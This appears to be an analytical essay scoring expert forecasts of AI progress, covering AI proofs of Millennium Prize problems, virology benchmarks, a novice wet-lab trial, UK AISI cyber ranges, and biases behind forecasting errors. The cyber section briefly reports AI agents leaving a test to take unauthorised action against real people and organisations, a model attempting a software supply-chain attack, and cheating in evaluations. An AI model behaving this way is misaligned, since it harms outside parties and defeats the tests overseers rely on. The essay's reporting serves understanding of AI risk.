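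Nobody can tell who was right about conceptual breakthroughs until mathematicians understand the proof. Torres reports a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which might suggest that it combines a vast number of known techniques. But the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of the proof's "new ideas". The sceptics may have been right that the problem needed new concepts but wrong that AI could not help to find them.

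### A proof without a prize

Neither proof necessarily settles LEAP's question. Under the rules in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the answer is "Yes" if there are credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and probably could not have been made without AI. If there are no credible reports, the answer is "No".

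Mayland took this to mean that the institute must accept the solution under its own prize rules. Those rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A "Yes" for 2027 would therefore have required a solution to be published by the end of 2025, only a few months after the survey. He put the chance at 2% regardless of his views on AI, and many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities also cited the waiting period.

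The wording also allows a looser reading, since a report that someone has found a solution is not the same as a prize. On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute published a statement on the Riemann proof, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026), the institute called the news a moment of enormous historic significance but said people must also gain a rigorous understanding of the proof. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) adds that a computer check alone does not meet the prize rules. A lenient judge might count the institute's statement as a credible report, though a strict one would wait.

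The scores depend on which reading is used. On the strict reading, the 2027 question will resolve "No", so the median expert's 10% earns a Brier score of 0.01 and Mayland's 2% earns 0.0004, both excellent. On the loose reading, it resolves "Yes", and the scores are 0.81 and 0.96, both terrible. Mayland would then score worse than the median expert, even though his forecasts for 2030 and 2040 show that he expected more from AI.

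The 2027 forecasts are therefore a poor measure of what the experts believed about AI. Someone who said 3% may have thought the mathematics was too hard for AI, or may simply have known that the rules require a two-year wait before the prize is awarded. The 2030 forecasts are a better measure, because a two-year wait would end in late 2028, but the award could come later. The institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, and if it doesn't accept code on a website as publication, the two-year wait for the Riemann proof has not begun.

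General acceptance could take time too. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof and no mathematician could confirm it with full certainty. It dated the statement 20 November, the day before the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the result. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a post about OpenAI's earlier results, Aaronson stresses that the association does not speak for mathematicians as a whole.

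### Other dated forecasts

*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a Metaculus question, comes closest to avoiding the timing problem. It is mainly about who or what solves the next problem, and leaves the date nearly open, up to the end of 2029. In November 2025, 230 people's combined forecast was a 38% chance that AI would solve it. If the Navier–Stokes proof counts, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.38, which is worse than a 50% forecast would get but much better than 0.81.

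A smaller group on the same site became less optimistic as the event approached. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires that AI work alone and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. In January 2025 the median date was December 2033, with a 39% chance of success before 2030. By June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median was December 2035 and the chance had fallen to 27%. Only 14 forecasters had taken part by the first date and 17 by the second, so a few newcomers could have caused the whole change. Alpöge's guidance probably rules out the Riemann proof for this question, and the Navier–Stokes proof would still need to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

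Small prediction markets are also weak evidence. In July 2025, the market *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put the chance of a solution between 2025 and 2029 at 31%, while another market of the same name put it at 55%. A trader who believed either price could have bet against the other.

Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) set a deadline of July 2025. The crowd's final forecast was a 0.1% chance, and the answer was "No". The forecast was correct but not very informative, because forecasts that a rare event won't happen are usually right.

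Hassabis's remark can also be scored roughly. A year and a half from January 2025 ends in July 2026, so the Navier–Stokes solution came about two months late, well within the 30% margin that Mullins allowed. Hassabis was nearly right about the problem, but he expected his own company to solve it, and the solution came from OpenAI. The Clay president's "very far away" can't be scored because it has no date.

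### How much one surprise can show

As with the Olympiad forecasts, one surprise is some evidence against a 10% forecast but doesn't prove it was bad. Suppose one forecaster had said 10% and another 50%. The second gave the event five times the probability, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the second by five to one. Someone who had trusted the first ten times as much should still favour the first, by two to one.

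Counting two solved problems makes the experts look much worse. A 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, spread evenly over the period, implies a chance of about one in 700 that two problems would be solved within 14 months. That figure assumes the two solutions were independent, which they surely weren't, because a second solution is much less surprising once AI systems are good enough to solve one very hard problem.

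The wider record is stronger evidence that something had changed. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four. A forecaster who extrapolated the average pace of those 34 years would have expected less than one resolution in six months. Ranking problems by mentions also guards against picking only the ones on which AI succeeded.

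A year earlier, AI's contributions had been incremental. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system, on 67 problems in 2025. It improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36. The mathematicians published these results in November, after LEAP's survey had closed, but the results give a fair idea of what the experts could have seen at the time.

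*Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about polynomials, by July 2026. In October OpenAI released 372 results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Almost all the results came from one AI agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so they needed far less human guidance than the Riemann proof.

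Even people who worked on these problems hadn't expected this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought one of the October results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". The full hypothesis was resolved six weeks later.

Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so its model made headway on roughly 9% of them, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. This points to a weakness in the base-rate argument, because the rate of one solution in 25 years reflects a few specialists spending much of their careers on each problem. A company that can attempt thousands of problems cheaply will solve some of them even if it fails on most. LEAP's question also required a solution to only one of six problems. If the outcomes were independent, a 10% chance of at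 least one solution meant a chance of less than 2% for each problem.

The evidence is against some people's suggestion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false. If the suggestion were true, the record would be less relevant to the sceptics' doubts about deep reasoning, since a program can sometimes find a counterexample by searching. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release the share was 21%.

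## Forecasts of dangerous biological and cyber abilities

A dangerous capability is an AI ability that could help someone cause severe harm. Forecasts about these capabilities usually predict both when AI will reach a given level on a test and what difference this will make outside the test. In biology, panels of experts and superforecasters have made both kinds of prediction, and their errors went in opposite directions. AI matched a team of leading virologists on a written test at least five years before most forecasters expected it to. But when beginners used AI in a real laboratory, far fewer succeeded than forecasters had predicted.

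### A virology test with no history

The written test was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built it to measure the practical advice that a student would normally get from an experienced colleague. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes 322 questions, each of which presents a laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next. About two-thirds include an image. Virologists wrote the questions from their own experience, other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The test covers standard methods that researchers use for beneficial work and leaves out material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

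SecureBio gave virologists only questions in the areas they had named as their specialties, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions in their specialties.

Before o3's result was public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The median respondent expected this after 2030, according to the study's abstract, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, released in July 2025, adds that AI had probably also reached a second ability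 in the survey, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected the surveyed abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

The scores rose fairly steadily. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, and o3 scored about ten points higher the following spring. SecureBio points out that AI had passed the typical virologist before the first reasoning models appeared, so no new training method explains the result.

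What came late was the measurement. For about a year, AI could give better answers than a typical specialist to questions that nobody had yet put to it. Forecasters had no long series of scores to extend, and they had little reason to know how badly virologists would do. Someone who imagined that a good virologist would score 60% would naturally have put the date much later. (Matching the top team is a higher standard than beating the median virologist, and nobody has shown that a model earlier than o3 could have met it.)

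An answer counts as right if it agrees with the consensus of a few virologists, so the low human scores show that individual virologists were worse than SecureBio expected at guessing what their colleagues would agree on. Language models learn from the writings of the whole field, so they may have the same advantage over one expert that the median of many forecasts has over one forecaster. That advantage is useful in a laboratory, but it doesn't mean a model can do everything a virologist can.

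The question about the top team described a breakthrough, although the Forecasting Research Institute did not classify its questions this way. The result came from an existing method, and the improvement that took AI past the threshold was incremental.

### Estimates of the risk

The forecasters' main task was to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then on the assumption that AI had reached various levels by early 2026. The median expert's answers included these:

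| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The last row includes two kinds of safeguards. AI companies keep their leading models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Governments require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove most of the added risk, and the generalist forecasters gave similar estimates.

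The figures also give a rough idea of how unlikely the experts thought the first assumption was. Suppose one person put the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk with the ability at 1.5%. The overall risk is an average of the risks with and without the ability, weighted by how likely each case is. The chance of having the ability by early 2026 therefore can't be more than one in five, even if the risk without it is zero. If the risk without it is 0.2%, the chance is only about one in thirteen. This is only a rough guide, because the medians may come from different people, but it agrees with the late dates that respondents gave.

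It is strange that the third row is lower than the second, because a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza virus sounds much more dangerous than one in which AI does well on a written test. The difference is small, and the two medians may come from different people, but the ordering suggests that the exact numbers deserve little weight.

Events can hardly settle whether 1.5% or 0.3% was the better estimate, because if no such epidemic happens in 2028, the two forecasts' Brier scores will differ by only about 0.0002. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a separate estimate using past cases and expert judgment. It assumes that AI lets an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might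 then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the paper equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and arrived at similar medians.

Since AI had already matched the top team, anyone who stood by the conditional estimate should have raised their overall estimate to about 1.5%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel later in 2025, the median for a very similar question was still 0.3%. This suggests that forecasters found a high test score less alarming once AI had achieved it than when it was hypothetical. It doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the second panel had different members, slightly more than a third of whom were superforecasters.

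### Beginners in a laboratory

Critics had warned against relying on tests like this. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that finding out whether AI increases biological risk requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way of testing that account. A written test does not require anyone to carry out the work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives VCT results for a newer model, likewise describes the test as measuring relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

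Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that together model rebuilding a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Neither group received any guidance beyond safety training and a session on using language models.

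Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would finish all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters** | 8% | 16% |
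| **Virologists** | 30% | 40% |
| **All forecasters** | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. For the second group, the median forecast implied a result of about 21 people out of 77, but the actual result was four.

The virologists were furthest off, mostly because they overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. They expected a success rate of 30%, more than four times the actual rate, perhaps because the tasks had become routine for the virologists themselves. They expected AI to raise the rate to 40%, a modest increase of a third. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, so the virologists may have judged the effect of AI quite well.

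The trial also does less to rule out an effect than the bottom row suggests. Only nine people finished in total, so the researchers could not measure AI's effect on completion precisely. Their 95% interval runs from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The median forecasts of 12% and 27% imply multiplying it by 2.25, which is within that range. The trial clearly contradicts the forecast that about a quarter of beginners would finish with AI's help, but it can't rule out that AI doubles a very small chance of finishing.

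Partial results were more favourable to AI. Participants with language models got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without. Finishing required success at every core task, so modest gains at each stage could fail to show up in the number of participants who finished, as can happen when language models attempt multi-step jobs.

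The models gave good instructions for routine procedures but often got important details wrong when participants needed a specific genetic sequence or reagent. The group with language models and the group without them both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the group with the models came to think the models were less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that they were missing out.

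AI helps beginners much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of problems related to biosecurity. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, unfamiliar equipment and weeks of work in which one contaminated sample can ruin the experiment.

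In an article published by METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues that such trials might underestimate how much AI could help someone more determined. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although interpreting images is a large part of what the VCT measures. Other people may also build tools that make the same models more useful. Still, he thinks the result shows that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. He also stresses that the result concerns beginners. No comparable trial has tested how much AI helps a team of experts, who have less to learn before they become dangerous.

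After the forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to predict the results if the trial were repeated with newer models. Their median forecasts for the group with AI were 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had just learned that they had been too optimistic about AI, and they now predicted close to no change. Four leading models came out during the eight weeks of the first trial, so they may have overcorrected.

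### The UK's simulated networks

Hacking is easier to test realistically because an AI system can do the whole job on a computer. But there have been few forecasts with specific dates besides those in AI Digest's survey, which were too low for 2025 scores on the Cybench hacking tests. In November 2026, OpenAI gave its GPT-6.2 Astra model the highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", though the company has changed its rating system since that survey.

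The best record of progress comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Some of its tests are *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

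In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The table gives the main results since then.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
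| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is the hardest of these networks. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasizes that its builders did not plant a route for an attacker to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security company, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra took almost three times as long.

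Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the models had succeeded the first time AISI tested them and added, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." That expectation is the closest thing to a forecast of the result, but it has no date or probability.

### Trend or jump in hacking ability

Pass-or-fail results make progress on The Last Ones look more abrupt than it was, because they don't show that models were completing more of the steps over time. Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed all 32 steps, but Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had completed about 16 on average and 22 in its best run.

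Another security firm's tests help with the larger change on Zero Energy, from no successes to nothing but successes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for the same two OpenAI models:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
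| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, while CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a complete attack. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, already had some success on both. It did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "easy" ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for an AI system. GPT-6 Astra did much better, roughly doubling the earlier score on most of these tests. When a test requires a model to take over a whole network, an improvement of this size can take it from never succeeding to always succeeding.

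There is also evidence that progress sped up. Like METR, AISI measures the length of tasks that models can complete, but it uses only hacking tasks and requires a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would make it 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI had not offered its curves as predictions, but extending either one would have produced forecasts that were too low within months.

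AISI could not say whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. When a model completes all the longest tasks, the results can show that it is ahead of the trend but not by how much. Nobody can therefore convert the jump into years of earlier progress, the way AI Impacts does for advances in bridges and ships.

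The apparent speed of progress also depends partly on how the tests are run. AISI limits each attempt on these tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but it allows up to 100 million on its ranges. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so a low one can hide an ability that a model already has. According to a later summary of AISI's research, raising the limit changes how fast AI appears to be advancing. The summary also reports cheating in all of AISI's cyber evaluations, which could inflate scores.

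Late measurement mattered less here than in virology. AISI had published a different evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in September, so the model could probably have beaten Zero Energy a couple of months before anyone reported it. The first model to beat the median virologist had been out for about a year when that result was reported.

If hacking skill follows from general progress in coding and reasoning, forecasters could have predicted some of this from ordinary software tests. Two findings suggest that it does. The doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking was close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results for software. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that when GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. One would expect such gains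 if several companies were improving the same general skills, but also if they had all begun training their models on hacking problems, and test scores can't distinguish the two.

### From a simulated network to a real one

People disagree about how far a model's success in taking over a simulated network would carry over to real companies' networks. In April, the blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) argued that Mythos Preview was less useful to an attacker than it looked. The model failed seven times out of ten, so each success would cost roughly $2,900 to $3,500. The post estimated that a human expert could do the job more reliably in 14 hours, for $1,750 to $2,625.

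Using AISI's figure of 20 hours, the human would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model. By December the argument from cost no longer held, because GPT-6.2 Astra beat a harder network every time for less than a tenth of the cost the post had estimated for Mythos Preview.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three other objections that still apply: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. It concludes that the test shows a big advance in ability but does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. We can't tell from the run counts alone how much the head start helped.

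The lack of a security team may be the most important limitation of AISI's cyber ranges. AISI says the ranges have had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so models didn't need to avoid detection. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a US government exercise in which human attackers got into both of the organisations they targeted. The water facility quickly noticed them and shut them out, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Two cases can't show which response is more typical, but they do show that an attack's success can depend on how defenders respond.

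Without waiting for a test with defenders, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. That advice is reasonable even if the sceptics are right, because an organisation that ignores its alerts is not much better protected than a simulated one with no defenders.

During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had gone outside the test and taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why the model Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack. This is evidence about how models behave as well as what they can do, and it came from an accident rather than a criminal's plan.

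Safeguards on commercial models protect the public only while criminals can't get equally capable models without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. If that gap held, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI warns against extrapolating this way because it measured the gap before it was clear whether open models could repeat the jump that began with Mythos Preview.

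## Why the errors differ: explanations compared across the cases

The table below collects the main forecasts described so far and adds a set from 2001, in which panels of medical experts estimated the chance that various breakthroughs would be in widespread use within twenty years. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) reported how those estimates turned out. "Too much" means forecasters expected more progress than happened, and "too little" means they expected less. "Reconstructed" means nobody sorted the forecasts at the time, so the label comes from reading the questions afterwards.

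| Forecast | Kind of advance | Forecasters expected | Horizon | Who classified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 "very likely" list | Mixed | Too much | 33 years | Reconstructed |
| 1967 "less likely" list | Mostly breakthroughs | Too much, on weak evidence | 33 years | Reconstructed |
| O'Hanlon's "high" grades | Large incremental | Too much for 7 of 8 | 20 years | O'Hanlon, in advance |
| O'Hanlon's "revolutionary" grades | Breakthrough: new result, existing method | About right for both | 20 years | O'Hanlon, in advance |
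| Medical breakthroughs | Breakthrough, in the organisers' sense | About right for most, but missed three | 20 years | The organisers, in advance |
| Solar and wind costs | Incremental | Too little | 4 years or more | Reconstructed |
| American nuclear costs | Incremental | Too much | Various | Reconstructed |
| Green hydrogen and direct air capture | Incremental, in young industries | Too much | 2 years | Reconstructed |
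| MATH scores | Incremental | Too little | 1 to 2 years | Reconstructed |
| AI Digest's five benchmarks | Incremental | Close, with errors both ways | 1 year | Reconstructed |
| Olympiad gold | Breakthrough: new result, disputed method | Too little | 3 years | Reconstructed |
| A Millennium problem | Breakthrough: new result, existing type of system | Too little, if the 2026 proofs count | 2 years | Reconstructed |
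| Matching the top virologists | Breakthrough: new result, existing method | Too little | 5 years or more | Reconstructed |
| Beginners in a laboratory | Incremental: a higher success rate | Too much | Months | Reconstructed |

Forecasters overestimated some advances and underestimated others, among both incremental advances and breakthroughs. An explanation for only one of these errors can therefore account for only some of the cases in the table.

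### Underestimating compound growth

A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage adds more each year than it did the year before. People who judge such growth by eye tend to extend it almost in a straight line. Wagenaar and Sagaria published the classic experiments on this in 1975. In this line of research, people see a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the last, and estimate a later value. According to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, a simple formula described the answers well:

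guess = last number shown × eᵝᵇⁿ

Here b is the true rate of growth, n is the number of steps ahead, and β is the share of the growth that the person takes into account. The full formula has another factor, for people's willingness to name large numbers, which was usually close to 1. Someone with a β of 1 would be right, but β was typically below 0.2. In the series above, b is 1, so the correct value four steps later is about 8,100. A person with a β of 0.2 would guess about 330.

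Seeing more of the series doesn't help. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same curves as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers gave answers about three times as high as students who saw seven, and closer to the truth. But β was near zero in every group, so having fewer numbers made students more willing to write down a large one without making them more sensitive to growth.

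Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, ran a similar experiment in March 2020, when the news was full of warnings about how fast COVID-19 could spread. They told Swiss university students that a country had 974 infections, growing by 26% a day, and asked how many it would have after 30 days. The correct answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000. Linear growth would have given about 8,600. Another group was given the same growth rate as a doubling every three days, and their median answer was 256,000. Most students in both groups knew that other people underestimate this kind of growth.

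Expertise reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Econlib (2009) describes a study in which about 90% of participants underestimated the combined effect of many years of economic growth, though experts underestimated it less than others did. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that the bias appears even among people with advanced mathematical education.

Working through the growth step by step makes a bigger difference. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) told Americans that infections were doubling every three days and asked for the total after 15 days. People who first wrote down four intermediate totals gave final estimates 173% higher than those of people who answered directly. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that logarithmic charts, which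 show steady percentage growth as a straight line, also help. That makes sense, because Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that the 521 people they tested extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias, but consistently underestimated exponential growth in noisy data.

This bias could explain why participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI spending to grow so slowly. It explains the energy forecasts less well. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people make considerably smaller errors when a series is falling, as solar costs were. Energy models also compound percentages correctly, so the error in their solar cost forecasts came from the yearly rate they used.

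The bias also can't explain forecasts that were too optimistic, or the errors on the virology test, which had no earlier scores to extend. Even a forecast below the trend may not be a sign of bias. Most exponential growth eventually levels off, so the forecaster may have misjudged the curve or may have expected it to flatten, and we can't tell which from the forecast alone.

Forecasters can also go wrong by taking the opposite view and expecting exponential growth nearly everywhere, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil does. Dan Luu used his blog to grade old predictions by well-known futurists, and he judged only 7% of a widely cited list of Kurzweil's to be accurate. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year and would be rising by more than a year per year within a decade. Luu puts the actual worldwide rise at the time at 0.3 years per year,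 much of it from poorer countries catching up.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that people expect linear change, then extends a seven-month doubling time to conclude that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. The multiplication is right, but a forecaster who expects exponential growth still has to judge how long it will last and whether the quantity that is doubling is the one that matters.

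### Plans that need many conditions to hold

Suppose a hydrogen plant needs a subsidy, a permit, a grid connection, working equipment and a customer to open on time. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the plant has only a 33% chance of opening on time (0.8⁵). Someone who considered the conditions one at a time would find each likely and might feel confident about the whole plan. In practice such conditions often succeed or fail together, which raises the chance above 33%, though never above 80%.

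The opposite happens when only one of several attempts needs to succeed. If three companies each have an independent 33% chance of reaching a goal, the chance that at least one gets there is 70%. Someone who found each company's plan doubtful would underestimate the chance that any of them succeeds. This could explain some of the errors in the 2022 tournament, since one system can set an AI record but cheap hydrogen needs many successful plants.

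Psychologists call the usual error about plans the *planning fallacy*, which Lin describes as a tendency to focus on the best case and ignore how far similar projects overran. In 1966, for example, the US Secretary of the Army said engineers had solved all the major problems of the Nike-X missile defence. The only site of its successor, Safeguard, opened in 1975 and closed within months because of its cost and doubts about whether it could stop a large attack.

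Sometimes the condition that fails has little to do with engineering. The US military spent years developing a laser, carried on a modified Boeing 747, to shoot down missiles just after launch. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, objected that a fleet of these aircraft would have to circle slowly inside enemy airspace, and the programme ended in 2011. Lin chose technologies that people had promoted as revolutionary, so these examples illustrate the fallacy but don't show how common it is.

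The laboratory trial, in which beginners had to succeed at every core task, fits this explanation well, as do O'Hanlon's disappointing chemical and biological sensors.

Solar power is harder to explain this way, because solar farms also need permits, finance and grid connections, yet costs fell faster than experts expected. Perhaps these conditions matter less once an industry has met them thousands of times, but that explanation is made up after the fact. Fye and colleagues provide broader evidence against the planning fallacy as a general explanation. If forecasters usually overlooked obstacles, most events would arrive later than predicted, but in the study's data, forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early.

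### Experts' motives and blind spots

Experts know their field better than other people do, but they may also want it to succeed. Lin describes how people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they don't. Managers who need money for a programme may also exaggerate its prospects on purpose. Motives can also make forecasts more cautious, as with the energy experts who feared ridicule for predicting very large falls in cost.

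Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, looked for signs of such motives in a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. Both were Delphi surveys, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers between rounds. Experts who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were more optimistic. Among the top experts, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy attributes this to their personal involvement and their underestimating how hard it is to put a technology into practice and spread it.

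He also compared different kinds of innovation, which few other studies have done. The optimism was stronger for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones. We would expect the opposite if excitement about breakthroughs were the main cause. However, the surveys were only nine and four years old when he wrote, so most of the long-range answers could not yet be checked. His results are therefore better evidence of which experts were more optimistic than of how wrong each group was.

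In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) compared experts' forecasts from an earlier study of the future of medical devices with what the technologies could do five years later. They found both false positives and false negatives, which they attribute to biases in the experts' thinking and motivation. They trace these biases to the experts' inability to keep reasoning in terms of functions. A function is what a device does for its user, regardless of how it does it.

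In one of the 2001 medical forecasts, the panel on heart disease gave a 100% chance that magnetic resonance imaging would replace catheters, thin tubes that doctors thread into the heart, for examining its arteries. It didn't, although some leading hospitals began to replace catheters with a different type of scan. The experts were roughly right that scans would take over this function, but they named the wrong type. A forecaster who names the wrong method makes two errors, a false positive for the method that failed and a false negative for the one that worked.

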